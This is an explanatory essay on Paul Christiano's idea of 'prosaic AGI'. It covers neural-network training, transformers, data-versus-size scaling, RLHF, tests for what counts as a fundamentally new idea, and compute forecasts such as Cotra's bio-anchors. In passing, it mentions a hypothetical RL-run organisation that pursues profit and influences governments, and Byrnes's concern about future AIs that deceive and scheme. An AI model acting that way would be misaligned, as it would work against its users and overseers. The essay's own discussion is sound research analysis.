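# Prosaic AGI: Can General AI Be Built Without Fundamentally New Ideas?

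## What is prosaic AGI?

Prosaic AGI is artificial general intelligence (AGI) built from known techniques, without any fundamentally new idea about the nature of intelligence. An AGI is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put forward the idea of prosaic AGI in a blog post of 19 November 2016, which the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, republished in November 2018. He thought it conceivable that people would build AGI without uncovering "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" or any "unknown unknowns". *What is prosaic alignment?*, an entry in AISafety.info's online guide to the field, uses that wording as its definition.

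An unknown unknown is a gap that researchers do not know they have. Nobody in 2016 knew how large an AGI would have to be or which training techniques would work best, but these were ordinary open questions that people could write down. Christiano argued that they could also write down a program that might reach superhuman performance if someone ran it with enough computing power and tuned its settings for long enough.

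The program he had in mind was a large neural network coupled to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and trained with some variant of reinforcement learning. Two years later, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he described the recipe more generally as picking an objective for scoring behaviour, picking a very broad class of possible models with attention and "internal cognitive workspaces" built in, and searching that class for a model that scores well.

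### The machinery

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. These pass through layers of simple arithmetic and come out as an answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. Programmers choose the layout of the layers, but the rules for telling dogs from cats emerge during training rather than being written by hand. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* gives the example of image classifiers, which develop internal representations of edges, shapes and whole objects, and, in one much-studied network, of wheels and dog heads.

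Gradient descent is the usual way of finding good values for the parameters. Cold Takes' *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* starts from the simplest relative of a neural network, a straight line *y = ax + b*, which has only two parameters, *a* and *b*. Take a single data point, *x* = 2 and *y* = 6, and begin with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The line predicts 2, so the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to each parameter, here −16 for *a* and −8 for *b*, and gradient descent moves each parameter a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.01, *a* becomes 1.16 and *b* becomes 0.08. The prediction rises to 2.4 and the squared error drops to 12.96. Then the procedure repeats. In general form, with θ for all the parameters together, *L* for the error and η for the step size, each step is

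θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ).

This method is roundabout for a straight line, because a formula gives the best *a* and *b* directly. A large neural network has no such formula, so training is a search that repeats the same small correction an enormous number of times.

What the network learns depends on what the error measures. In pretraining, developers train a large network to predict text or other data before they train it for any particular task. They might hide the next word of a sentence and score the network on its prediction. The correct answer is already in the text, so no one has to label it, and the training data can include a sizeable part of everything people have put online.

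In reinforcement learning (RL), a system observes its situation, tries an action, and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. The system thereby learns a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. Training doesn't require knowing the right action in advance, only how to score the result. RL also shows why Christiano wanted memory in the architecture. A policy that reacts only to its current observation fails when that observation leaves out something relevant, such as what lay behind the door a minute ago. Memory keeps earlier observations, and attention lets the network weigh information by how much it matters for the current step.

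Christiano wrote the post because of alignment, which he defined for 80,000 Hours as the problem of building AI systems that are trying to do what we want them to do. Because the definition concerns what a system is trying to do, a system can misread a request and still be aligned in this sense, while a highly competent system that pursues profit or clicks at its users' expense is not. Profit and clicks are easy to use as rewards because they are easy to count, but what we want is much harder to turn into a number.

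### AI in late 2016

In November 2016, most of what people now know of AI from chatbots did not exist. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, was seven months away, and OpenAI's first GPT model was a year and a half away.

AI's successes in 2016 were impressive but narrow. In March, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. An earlier DeepMind system had learned to play dozens of Atari games from only the screen pixels and the score, many of them at human level or better. Neural networks had become the standard method for speech recognition and image classification, and that autumn Google was moving its translation service onto them. The memory ingredient also existed on a small scale. In October, DeepMind published a network that could read from and write to an external memory, and showed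 it working out routes on the London Underground.

None of these systems could do another's job. AlphaGo could not play chess or explain a move. No program could write a page of coherent prose on a subject the user chose, or take on a new task from a description in plain English. It was bold to propose that the methods behind these systems might be enough for AGI, with nothing fundamental missing. Even in 2018, Christiano tentatively compared existing systems to insects, telling 80,000 Hours that they had plausibly reached that level of sophistication.

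In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) reviewed his 2015 forecast and found that he had misjudged how fast several methods would improve. Deep reinforcement learning (RL) had improved a little faster than he expected, and transfer learning, the reuse of skills from one task in another, had improved more slowly. Unsupervised learning, the family of methods that includes pretraining, surprised him most by improving "way faster" than he expected. Because he had been surprised too often, he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates for AGI from 25 years to 35. This is one forecaster's retrospective, but it suggests a gap in Christiano's 2016 recipe, whose two ingredients emphasized RL and did not include pretraining on a vast body of text.

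### What the word leaves open

"Prosaic" describes the ideas used to build a system, not how capable it is. In the 2016 post, Christiano wrote of "prosaic superhuman AGI", and his central worry only makes sense for a powerful system. He imagined an autonomous organisation, run by RL for profit, that outcompetes human firms at making widgets and also at influencing governments. He expected that familiar techniques, if they reached AGI at all, could continue past the human level, though some later readers took prosaic systems to be modest ones that fall short of superintelligence.

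A prosaic AGI could still be difficult and interesting to build, and could depend on thousands of small discoveries and an immense amount of engineering. Christiano assumed that developers would learn a lot along the way, including which of the candidate approaches works, how to design and train powerful models, and what the experiments show. They would still have to settle on network architectures, optimisation methods and extra training objectives.

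Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Christiano for 80,000 Hours, asked him roughly how much AI could change and still count as prosaic. Christiano answered that machine-learning researchers might find the finished system quite different from their work of 2018, but the difference need not matter to a safety researcher as long as the system was still a black box that takes inputs, produces outputs, receives a score and adjusts to score better. That is a sensible criterion for someone developing safety techniques, who needs to know only whether the techniques will still apply. But it is not obviously equivalent to "no fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". A profound discovery about reasoning could change how the black box works inside without changing any of these outward features, so the definition needs a separate test of what counts as a new insight.

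Christiano has also described prosaic AGI even more loosely. *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, refers to AI that looks like current systems, or to "an extrapolation of existing techniques". AISafety.info defines prosaic AGI more narrowly, as the assumption that existing techniques are sufficient if developers scale them far enough.

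That tighter version is close to a different proposition, the scaling hypothesis. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern traces it to a few pioneers of early neural-network research and describes it as the radical theory that intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. If the scaling hypothesis is true, AGI can be prosaic, but AGI could also be prosaic if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that bigger networks stop improving, and that developers get past this with better data, better memory and many modest improvements to training. That would count against the scaling hypothesis, but the resulting AGI would still be prosaic.

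### Possible, likely, worth assuming

People argue about prosaic AGI as if at least three claims were one: that it is possible, that it is likely, and that safety researchers should assume it when they choose what to work on. These claims need different evidence, and someone can hold one without the others.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano's main argument that prosaic AGI is possible is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection produced human intelligence by repeatedly varying genomes slightly and keeping those whose organisms reproduced best. Machine learning is also a search guided by a score, so with enough computation, a search of this general kind ought to produce general intelligence too. His "really naïve" estimate, based on the neurons in all the brains that ever existed, is that this might take about 20 orders of magnitude more computation than the machine-learning experiments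 of 2018.

He went through several ways in which the argument might fail:

- The natural world may be too rich to recreate on a computer. He answered that most of the complexity that mattered came from other organisms, which a simulation full of competing agents supplies for free. The exact chemistry of how materials break began to matter only once humans were building technology, and by then they were already intelligent.
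- Brains may do far more computing than a count of neurons suggests, for instance inside each cell. He doubted it, because brains spend a huge amount of energy on sending signals over long distances, which would be odd if the important work happened somewhere else.
- Evolution may simply have got lucky, and we could only ever find ourselves on a planet where it did. Here he borrowed a point from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Octopuses are clever too, and the last ancestor they share with humans was some simple worm, so any great stroke of luck probably came very early, before there were vertebrates at all.

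The replies are reasonable, but none offers experimental evidence. Even if they all hold, the argument shows little more than possibility in principle. A sceptic can accept that a planet-sized rerun of evolution would work and still expect that nobody will ever pay for one, and that AGI will require an idea that makes the search affordable.

The likelihood of prosaic AGI therefore depends largely on how much computation it would take and whether developers could afford it. Christiano thought that faster computers and bigger budgets would close a good part of the gap, and that deliberate design might need far less computation than evolution used. But some human traits, such as curiosity, prove useful only over a lifetime. To find such a trait by blind search, a developer might have to simulate whole lifetimes for every candidate, and a complex trait could have far too many candidates to test.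 He also noticed that people draw opposite conclusions from the same progress. One person sees insect-level machines and concludes that we have come a substantial part of the way to human intelligence, while another sees that insects show almost none of the interesting features of reasoning. Even if the known techniques would eventually produce AGI, someone might find a new idea first and use that instead. In 2016 Christiano called the chance of prosaic AGI only "reasonable", above 10%.

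The research assumption requires less belief than either of these. In the interview, Christiano introduced prosaic AI as "a motivating goal for research" and twice set aside whether he thought it likely. Researchers can prepare for prosaic AGI without expecting it, just as an engineer designs a bridge to withstand a flood that probably won't come in her lifetime. A system that resembles today's also gives them something concrete to prepare for.

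People who find prosaic AGI plausible can also reject the assumption. Christiano's best-known opponents on this question worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. He told 80,000 Hours that they disagreed with him only somewhat about whether current methods could produce general intelligence, but starkly about what would follow. They thought such an AGI would be close to impossible to align, and that researchers should look for another way to build one.

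## What would count as a fundamentally new insight?

Prosaic AGI is defined as AGI built without fundamentally new insights, but Christiano's 2016 post gives no test for what makes an idea "fundamentally new". There are at least five possible tests. An idea could count as new because it changes what we know about intelligence, because nobody could have named it beforehand, because it replaces the existing method, because it makes systems much more capable with the same amount of computation, or because it changes the alignment problem. These tests often give different results, as applying them to real ideas shows.

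### Three ideas to test

**The transformer.** Before 2017, the leading translation networks were mostly recurrent: they read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. The best ones also used attention to look back at particular words. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, threw out the recurrence and kept the attention. In their design, each word *i* gets a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, all of them lists of numbers. The network compares the word's query with every word's key, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values:

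output*ᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*, where *wᵢⱼ* = exp(*qᵢ*·*kⱼ*/√*d*) / Σ*ₘ* exp(*qᵢ*·*kₘ*/√*d*)

and *d* is the length of a query. In "the cup fell off the shelf and it broke", the word "it" can draw mostly on "cup". During training no word has to wait for a summary of the words before it, so a computer can process them all at once. The new network beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a score for how closely a machine translation matches human ones, and took much less time to train.

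**Balancing data against model size.** A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a bigger network or train on more text. A common formula for the resulting error is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and *E* is the error that no amount of either can remove. Training takes roughly *C* = 6*ND* operations. For a fixed *C*, the error is lowest when *N* grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)) and *D* as *C*^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both grow as the square root of *C*, so a developer with four times the computation should double the network and double the text.

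Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and reached this equal-scaling rule. They then tested it by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion but was trained on four times as much data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. The usual rule of thumb is now about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Gopher and GPT-3 at only one or two tokens per parameter. It treats the figure of 20 as a calibration from real training runs, since it does not follow cleanly from the fitted formula.

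**Training from human feedback.** *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), published in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper, replaced a hand-written reward with one learned from people. A person looks at pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A second neural network learns to predict rewards that fit those choices. If the clips' total predicted rewards are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^*R*₁/(e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂). Totals of 3 and 1 give 88%. If the person picks the second clip anyway, training narrows the gap between the totals. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system to earn the predicted reward. Developers now call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

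### Understanding

On the understanding test, an idea is fundamentally new if it changes what people know about how intelligence works. This test is the closest to Christiano's own wording. It also fits the historian Thomas Kuhn's distinction between "normal science", which fills in the details of an accepted framework, and the occasional revolution that replaces the framework. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) lists Newton's laws, Darwin's theory and plate tectonics among the revolutions, and contrasts such conceptual changes with "a clever optimization".

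The 2022 finding on data and model size is a good example of a clever optimisation. An earlier estimate, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had led developers to put too much of their budget into size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the causes that later researchers found for the error: Kaplan's models were small, the parameter counts left out the tables that turn words into numbers, and every run used the same warm-up period at the start of training. Correcting the estimate was valuable normal science, but it didn't explain how intelligence works. Human feedback doesn't count as a fundamentally new insight either, because it was a way of obtaining a reward. The transformer is harder to classify. Vaswani and colleagues argued for it on translation quality and training time, but its success also showed that a network can handle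 language well without reading it in order, which is at least a small discovery about language ability.

The test is hard to apply to AI because the field has no accepted framework for a new idea to overturn. Levine points out in *Cargo Cult AI* that no comprehensive theory explains what intelligence is or how it arises. Even in mature sciences, Kuhn's frameworks are hard to identify because scientists rarely state them explicitly, as *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) observes. AI may also be a different kind of science, one in which a better design need not come with a better theory. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, called it a science of the artificial, whose aim is to make something, and *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concludes from this that AI is a matter of design and engineering.

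Issawiki's *Prosaic AI* raises the possibility that intelligence has a simple core algorithm and that a large enough training run would find it. The network's parameters would then contain the most important idea in the field without anyone having thought of it. The resulting AGI looks prosaic, because its developers needed no new idea to build it. But Christiano's 2016 wording was about whether the AGI would "reveal" new ideas, and researchers might later extract the algorithm. The sensible reading is to count only what people had to know to build the system. Otherwise an AGI could stop being prosaic years after its release because someone had understood how it worked.

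### Foreseeability

Another approach is to ask an informed person beforehand to list the ways AGI might work. An idea is fundamentally new if that list could not have included it. This turns Christiano's "unknown unknowns" into a usable test, and it needs no theory of intelligence.

In 2016, Christiano imagined asking someone in 1990 to write down a concrete way that an AGI might work. He thought they could easily have put 10–20% of their probability on the cluster of possibilities that he was calling prosaic AGI. If asked instead what *prosaic* AGI would look like, they could have given the same cluster 20–40%. The second range is twice the first, which implies that this person would have given prosaic AGI of some kind about even odds. But these figures are Christiano's guesses, made when he already knew which of the old approaches had started to work.

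Some real forecasts exist. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay, suggests that the algorithms and hardware for passing human exams, or even the Turing test, might already exist and lack only the right training data. It does not anticipate the transformer, but its broad guess was good.

The test is hard to apply when people confuse naming an idea with expecting it to work. Researchers had discussed deep neural networks for decades, but according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most of the machine-learning community did not anticipate their takeover around 2013 because it thought them computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. Human feedback has a similar history. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) cites work on learning from preferences going back to 2012, but Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact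 of RLHF research* that, before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

For prosaic AGI, naming is the better standard, because a method that people have already written papers on is not an unknown unknown, even if it may not work. By this standard, none of the three ideas was fundamentally new when it appeared. The right balance of data and model size was already an open question, though the answer was surprising. The best translation systems already used attention before the transformer, and *adaptNMT* (2024) describes trying attention on its own as "a natural line of investigation". That description was written seven years later, with the benefit of hindsight, but Christiano's recipe of November 2016 already included attention.

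### Method, and where Goertzel drew the line

Many arguments about new paradigms are about method. In these arguments, an idea counts as new if it replaces the architecture or the learning procedure. This test is appealing because anyone can apply it by reading the code. The transformer counts as new in architecture, because it removed recurrence, but not in learning procedure, because developers still train it by gradient descent. Changing the ratio of data to parameters replaces neither. Human feedback is a partial case because it introduces a new source of reward but optimizes it with a standard algorithm.

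Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, mostly used this test when he argued that incremental improvements to chatbots would not lead to human-level AGI with any realistic amount of computation. Unusually for a sceptic, he specified which systems he meant. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) included ChatGPT and similar systems, fine-tuned versions of them, and products built on them. He also included hybrids with a quite different component, such as the mathematical engine Wolfram Alpha, as long as the language model controls the system and handles most of the communication with the user.

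A system falls outside the class if its language model is just one part among many, neither coordinating the others nor supplying most of the intelligence, or if the language model itself acquires "radically novel architectural or dynamical elements". Goertzel's examples are replacing backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the error slopes for gradient descent, with a significantly different learning algorithm, and training a transformer jointly with a large knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things.

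Goertzel's boundary is useful because he drew it in advance, so a later success can count for or against him. He admitted that it was imprecise and that borderline cases could stretch it until it was meaningless. The hardest part to apply is probably deciding which component supplies most of the intelligence, because nobody has a way to measure that.

Goertzel also draws the boundary in a different place from Christiano. He thought that crudely adding a memory to a language model would not be enough for pursuing long-term goals, and that integrating one deeply would lead "well beyond LLMs in their current form". But Christiano's 2016 recipe included memory, so a language model with a deeply integrated memory could fall outside Goertzel's class and still be prosaic. Goertzel could therefore be right that chatbots of the 2023 kind won't become AGI even if Christiano is right that AGI needs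 no fundamentally new idea.

The method test can also be too sensitive. Developers sometimes change the optimiser, the rule that converts error slopes into parameter updates. This changes the learning procedure, but in small-scale experiments Gundlach and colleagues found that it reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Hardly anyone would call that a fundamental insight. "Replaces" therefore has to mean more than swapping one component for another, and how much more is a matter of judgement.

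### Effect

An idea is fundamentally new under the effect test if it sharply raises what a system can do with a given amount of computation, or makes capability improve faster as computation grows. Researchers express this as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs computation *C* to reach some level of performance and the new one needs only *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). If *f* is constant, the idea reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale, while if *f* grows with *C*, the reduction is greater at larger scales.

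The transformer does well by this standard. Gundlach and colleagues measured its gain over a standard recurrent network as about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. The gain from the 2022 rebalancing also grows with scale, though they put it below tenfold over much of the range that developers now use.

The size of human feedback's effect is disputed. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that it mattered little commercially at that point, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. A commenter objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated ChatGPT's impact at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had spread because of its chat format and easy access, and because people had not noticed how good language models already were.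 They were partly measuring different things. The effect test concerns jumps in what a model can do per unit of computation, and a product can win a huge audience without one.

Forecasters will like the numbers this test produces, but those numbers depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of models can appear to improve exponentially against one reference algorithm and not at all against another. The result also depends on when someone runs the test. Backpropagation was in place by the 1980s, but Levine notes that neural networks took off only once there were large datasets and fast graphics chips. Someone who judged backpropagation by its effect in 1990 would have found little, even though it was the same idea that worked on better hardware in 2012.

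### Safety relevance

Christiano's interest was practical. When 80,000 Hours asked him how much AI could change and still be prosaic, his answer implied that an idea is fundamentally new if it changes the alignment problem, so that a safety technique that should have worked no longer does, or one that was hopeless becomes feasible. By that standard, the transformer by itself changed little, because it is still a black box in his sense. A better balance of data and parameters also changes little.

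Human feedback looked unremarkable on most of the other tests, but it has the strongest claim to being a new insight on this one, because it changed how the alignment problem looked. In 2016 Christiano wrote that there was no way to use RL to carry out human wishes rather than to pursue "some concrete and easily-calculated reward signal". Seven months later he and his colleagues had a working method for learning the reward from people. He didn't regard this as a solution to alignment, and he expected simple versions to run into trouble where people can't judge the consequences of an AI's actions. But more ambitious proposals reuse the central ingredient, a reward learned from an expensive human judge.

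In *Foom & Doom 2*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies the test differently. When an AI produces an output as part of a skilful plan, he asks why it produced that output and not another. For language models, his answer is 99% that a human would have written something like it. He expects the case for deception and scheming to apply much more to future AIs than to today's. If he is right, the important change is in where capabilities come from, and a developer could make that change with the same architecture and no new idea, by shifting the balance from imitation towards trial and error.

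This also shows the weakness of safety relevance as a definition. People can't apply the definition without a view about what makes alignment hard, and they disagree about that. For example, Byrnes's shift is still prosaic by Christiano's black-box standard, but someone who shares Byrnes's worry may think no change could be bigger.

### Why the verdicts disagree

"Yes" in this table means that the idea counts as fundamentally new on that test.

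| Test | Transformer (2017) | Data and model size (2022) | Human feedback (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Slightly: language doesn't require reading in order | No: it corrected an estimate | No: it supplied a reward |
| Foreseeability | No: attention was already in use | No: a known question, though a surprising answer | No: related papers from 2012 |
| Method | Yes for architecture, no for learning procedure | No | Partly: learned reward, standard RL |
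| Effect | Yes: a large gain that grows with scale | Partly: a smaller gain that also grows | Disputed |
| Safety relevance | Not directly | No | Yes |

The tests give conflicting answers for every idea except perhaps the 2022 finding, and even that finding let a model beat another four times its size. They conflict because the size of a conceptual step can differ greatly from the size of its consequences. Correcting the ratio of training data to model size takes no new view of the mind, but it is very valuable if every large developer has the ratio wrong. Backpropagation was a deep idea, but computers took decades to become fast enough to use it.

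### How coarsely to describe an idea

Several of these verdicts depend on how broadly the idea is described. Levine writes that essentially all the foundational concepts of neural networks were in place by the 1980s, and she treats the transformer as a neural network "with the addition of attention". Nothing in the table is new when described this broadly. But she also argues that AI will not reach AGI without "fundamental algorithmic innovations". If attention was only an addition, an equally important future advance should count as one too, and a few of those might be enough for AGI. Her argument works only if the missing innovations are larger than the transformer was, which needs a separate argument.

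Jack Morris goes further in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He counts four breakthroughs behind modern AI, among them the transformer and human feedback, and argues that the mechanisms underlying all four existed by the 1990s. In his view, each breakthrough opened up a new source of data, such as the text of the web or people's ratings of answers. His point about data is fair, but his argument relies on descriptions like "supervised learning" and "reinforcement learning", which cover almost everything anyone has tried. Morris also dates human feedback to a 2022 OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions. The date could as easily be 2012, for learning from preferences, or 2017, for doing so with deep networks, depending on how the idea is described.

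The blogger Scott Alexander treats newness as a matter of degree. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he arranges the discoveries behind language models as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through deep learning to the transformer, and asks which common ancestor AGI will share with today's models. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun, for example, is sceptical of language models but thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning. Such an AGI would be a new paradigm relative to the transformer but would still belong to the deep learning paradigm. The tree is more useful than arguing about the word "paradigm", though someone still has to decide how early a branch must split off to count as fundamentally new.

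Christiano's claim that people could already write down a candidate program in 2016 suggests that an idea should be described specifically enough for a competent programmer to start work, with the remaining unknowns left as choices to explore. "A machine that learns" is too broad, and the exact layout of the transformer is more specific than necessary. "A large neural network with attention and memory, trained by RL" is about right, and the transformer is one of the networks a programmer could have reached from that description. Someone in 1990 could have written something similar, but probably without attention.

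### Choosing a test

Foreseeability is the most workable of the five tests for deciding whether an AGI is prosaic, as long as the idea is described specifically enough to program from. Understanding is closer to Christiano's wording, and it would be the better test if there were a theory of intelligence to compare new ideas with. Until there is one, people who apply it will mostly report how profound an idea feels to them.

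Forecasters have less reason to care whether an idea is profound, because they want to know how much computation AGI will take. They should judge an idea by its effect on that amount, so a dull correction that cuts it by a factor of five deserves more of their attention than an elegant theory that doesn't reduce it. Anyone who claims that current systems cannot become AGI should follow Goertzel and name the changes in method that would make a system different enough that the claim no longer applies. Otherwise sceptics can call any success a new paradigm, and enthusiasts can call it more of the same. Safety researchers need to know whether their techniques will still work, so an unoriginal change in how a system learns may matter more to them than a brilliant change in its architecture.

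A test based on foreseeability also has to specify a date. An informed person could have guessed at the transformer in late 2016 but probably not in 1990, so whether it counts as a known technique depends on which year's knowledge the test uses.

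## Does the definition move as techniques become familiar?

"Known techniques" refers to different techniques in different years. In 2016, Christiano had in mind large neural networks with memory and attention, trained by RL. Someone who uses the phrase in 2026 will probably also include pretraining on text, human feedback, reasoning models (which produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer) and agents (models that act in a loop, usually with tools). If both said that known techniques are enough for AGI, they would be making different claims.

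"Known techniques" can mean those known at a stated date, such as November 2016 (the fixed-date reading), or those known whenever someone uses the phrase (the moving reading). Techniques accumulate, so those known in 2025 include those known in 2016. If the techniques of 2016 are enough for AGI, those of 2025 must be enough too, but the reverse doesn't follow. An AGI built with the techniques of 2025 would therefore not show that Christiano was right in 2016.

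Now suppose that developers finish an AGI in year *T*. By then they know every technique inside it, so *K*(*T*) is sufficient whatever the AGI needed. The fixed-date claim can fail, but on the moving reading every AGI is prosaic as soon as its methods are familiar. A forecast that uses the moving reading has content when someone makes it, but becomes empty when people later judge it by the techniques known in their own day.

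### "2025!Prosaic AI"

In December 2025, users of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI, ran into this problem while looking for a name for what AI companies were building. One user complained that there was no good word for it. "LLM" (large language model) no longer quite fitted, "frontier models" excluded less advanced ones, and "prosaic AI systems" was descriptive but wordy.

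A commenter suggested dropping "systems" and pointed to AISafety.info's definition, but objected that every training technique becomes prosaic once it stops being "new and shiny". Someone replied that they didn't want to have to talk about "the models previously known as prosaic". One half-joking solution was to add a date to the term, as in "2025!Prosaic AI" or, for more precision, "2025-12-17!Prosaic AI".

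The joke's suggestion of a date stamp is sensible, because a stamp is easy to add and keeps the set of techniques from growing unnoticed. But it doesn't settle how much developers can change those techniques before they count as new, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

### One system, three dates

One example is a coding agent built in 2026. Its developers pretrained a large transformer on human-written text and code, fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and then spent at least as much computation again on RL, using artificial tasks with checkable answers. The agent reasons at length before it acts, and it can run programs and search the web. Under the foreseeability test, it is built from known techniques if an informed person at the chosen date could have described it well enough for someone to program it from the description.

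The difficult case is 2016, because Christiano's recipe arguably covers the transformer and the RL but not the pretraining on text. Researchers had trained networks to predict text for years, so an informed person could have named pretraining as an ingredient, but few would have made it the foundation. Most of the ingredients were known but their combination wasn't, so a programmer who started from the 2016 recipe would probably have trained an agent by RL from scratch and ended up with something quite different.

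**2020.** Much of the combination had been described by July 2020. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when "transformative AI" might arrive, Ajeya Cotra (2020) described how developers could automate customer service calls. They would pretrain a language model on internet text, fine-tune it on call transcripts, and keep improving it with RL from human ratings. She thought a similar process would work for code. Language models were already completing programmers' lines, and RL could improve them with rewards based on whether the code ran and passed tests, some of which the model might write itself. This is close to the 2026 agent's training. The main doubt is whether it covers the agent's long reasoning before each action, since OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model only in 2024.

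*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), described reasoning models as chatbots "with somewhat higher capabilities" and treated agents that use tools as part of the existing paradigm. On this view, the remaining work was all a matter of scale, data and tuning.

The agent doesn't change, but whether it counts as prosaic goes from arguable to obvious as its techniques become familiar. If a larger version became an AGI, someone who wrote "known techniques will be enough" in 2016 would deserve far more credit than someone who wrote it in 2025.

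### Freezing the ideas of 2020

Cotra's main question in the same report turned the fixed-date reading into something she could calculate with. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, using the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Her formula for the number of operations was

*C* = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α.

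*F* is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. *P* is its number of parameters, and *KP*^α estimates how many data points it must learn from. *H* is the length of each data point in subjective seconds, or roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped.

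Cotra's central value for *F* was 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and her central value for *P* was about 3 × 10¹⁴. If such a model needed 10¹³ data points of 1,000 subjective seconds each, training would take 10¹⁶ × 10³ × 10¹³ = 10³² operations. But she thought *H* could be anything from one second to several years, and her median rose from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ across that range. She also gave weight to other estimates, such as one based on all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. Fixing the date made the question precise, but it was still extremely hard to answer. Altogether, her answer covered about 22 orders of magnitude, as she explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

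The device freezes the kind of system. In the part of the model that Cotra trusted most, the future system has roughly the ratio of computation to parameters that neural networks had in 2020, and its need for data follows trends measured on those networks. She let the cost improve. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report, gives her assumptions: algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, all up to some limit. The model becomes affordable in the first year *t* for which

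*C*/*A*(*t*) ≤ *Q*(*t*) × *M*(*t*),

where *A* is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020, *Q* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *M* is the most that anyone will spend. A requirement of 10³² operations, halved every 2.5 years, falls to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ by 2035.

In a follow-up report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, Tom Davidson made one of the permissions explicit. He assumed that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, provided that the experts of 2020 had two to five years to experiment with it. This allowance is reasonable because nobody in 2020 had designed a training run a million times larger than the existing ones, and working out how to do it is the ordinary engineering that Christiano always expected.

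The weak point is *A*(*t*). Davidson's framework counts every kind of algorithmic progress as a reduction in the computation needed, so one operation with the software of 2025 might do the work of ten with the software of 2020. A small change to the training settings and a new theory of learning would both go into the same number. If some amount of computation would have been enough in 2020, then by construction no later idea was strictly necessary, and new ideas can only reduce the computation needed. The method therefore assumes that AGI could be prosaic and estimates how much computation it would take. It can't test that assumption, although Cotra did set aside 10% of her probability for the case in which all her estimates were much too low.

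How quickly *A* grows also matters a great deal, because a forecast that nominally holds ideas fixed can go badly wrong if it misjudges the improvements it allows. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, judged that Cotra's premises had held up impressively but that her date for AGI, around 2050, was about twenty years too late. Algorithmic progress is an obvious possible cause. Doubling every 2.5 years gives a fourfold gain between 2020 and 2025, while tripling every year, which is closer to later measurements, gives a gain of about 240 times.

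### Two definitions from one company

Shah and colleagues needed to define the current paradigm because their safety plan assumed it would continue. Their definition rests on three foundational ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and finding algorithmic innovations that make learning and search more efficient. It also includes the surrounding tools and the software that turns models into agents. Their examples of systems that would break the assumption were AI that hardly learns at all, like the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s, and mind uploading, the emulation of particular people's brains on computers.

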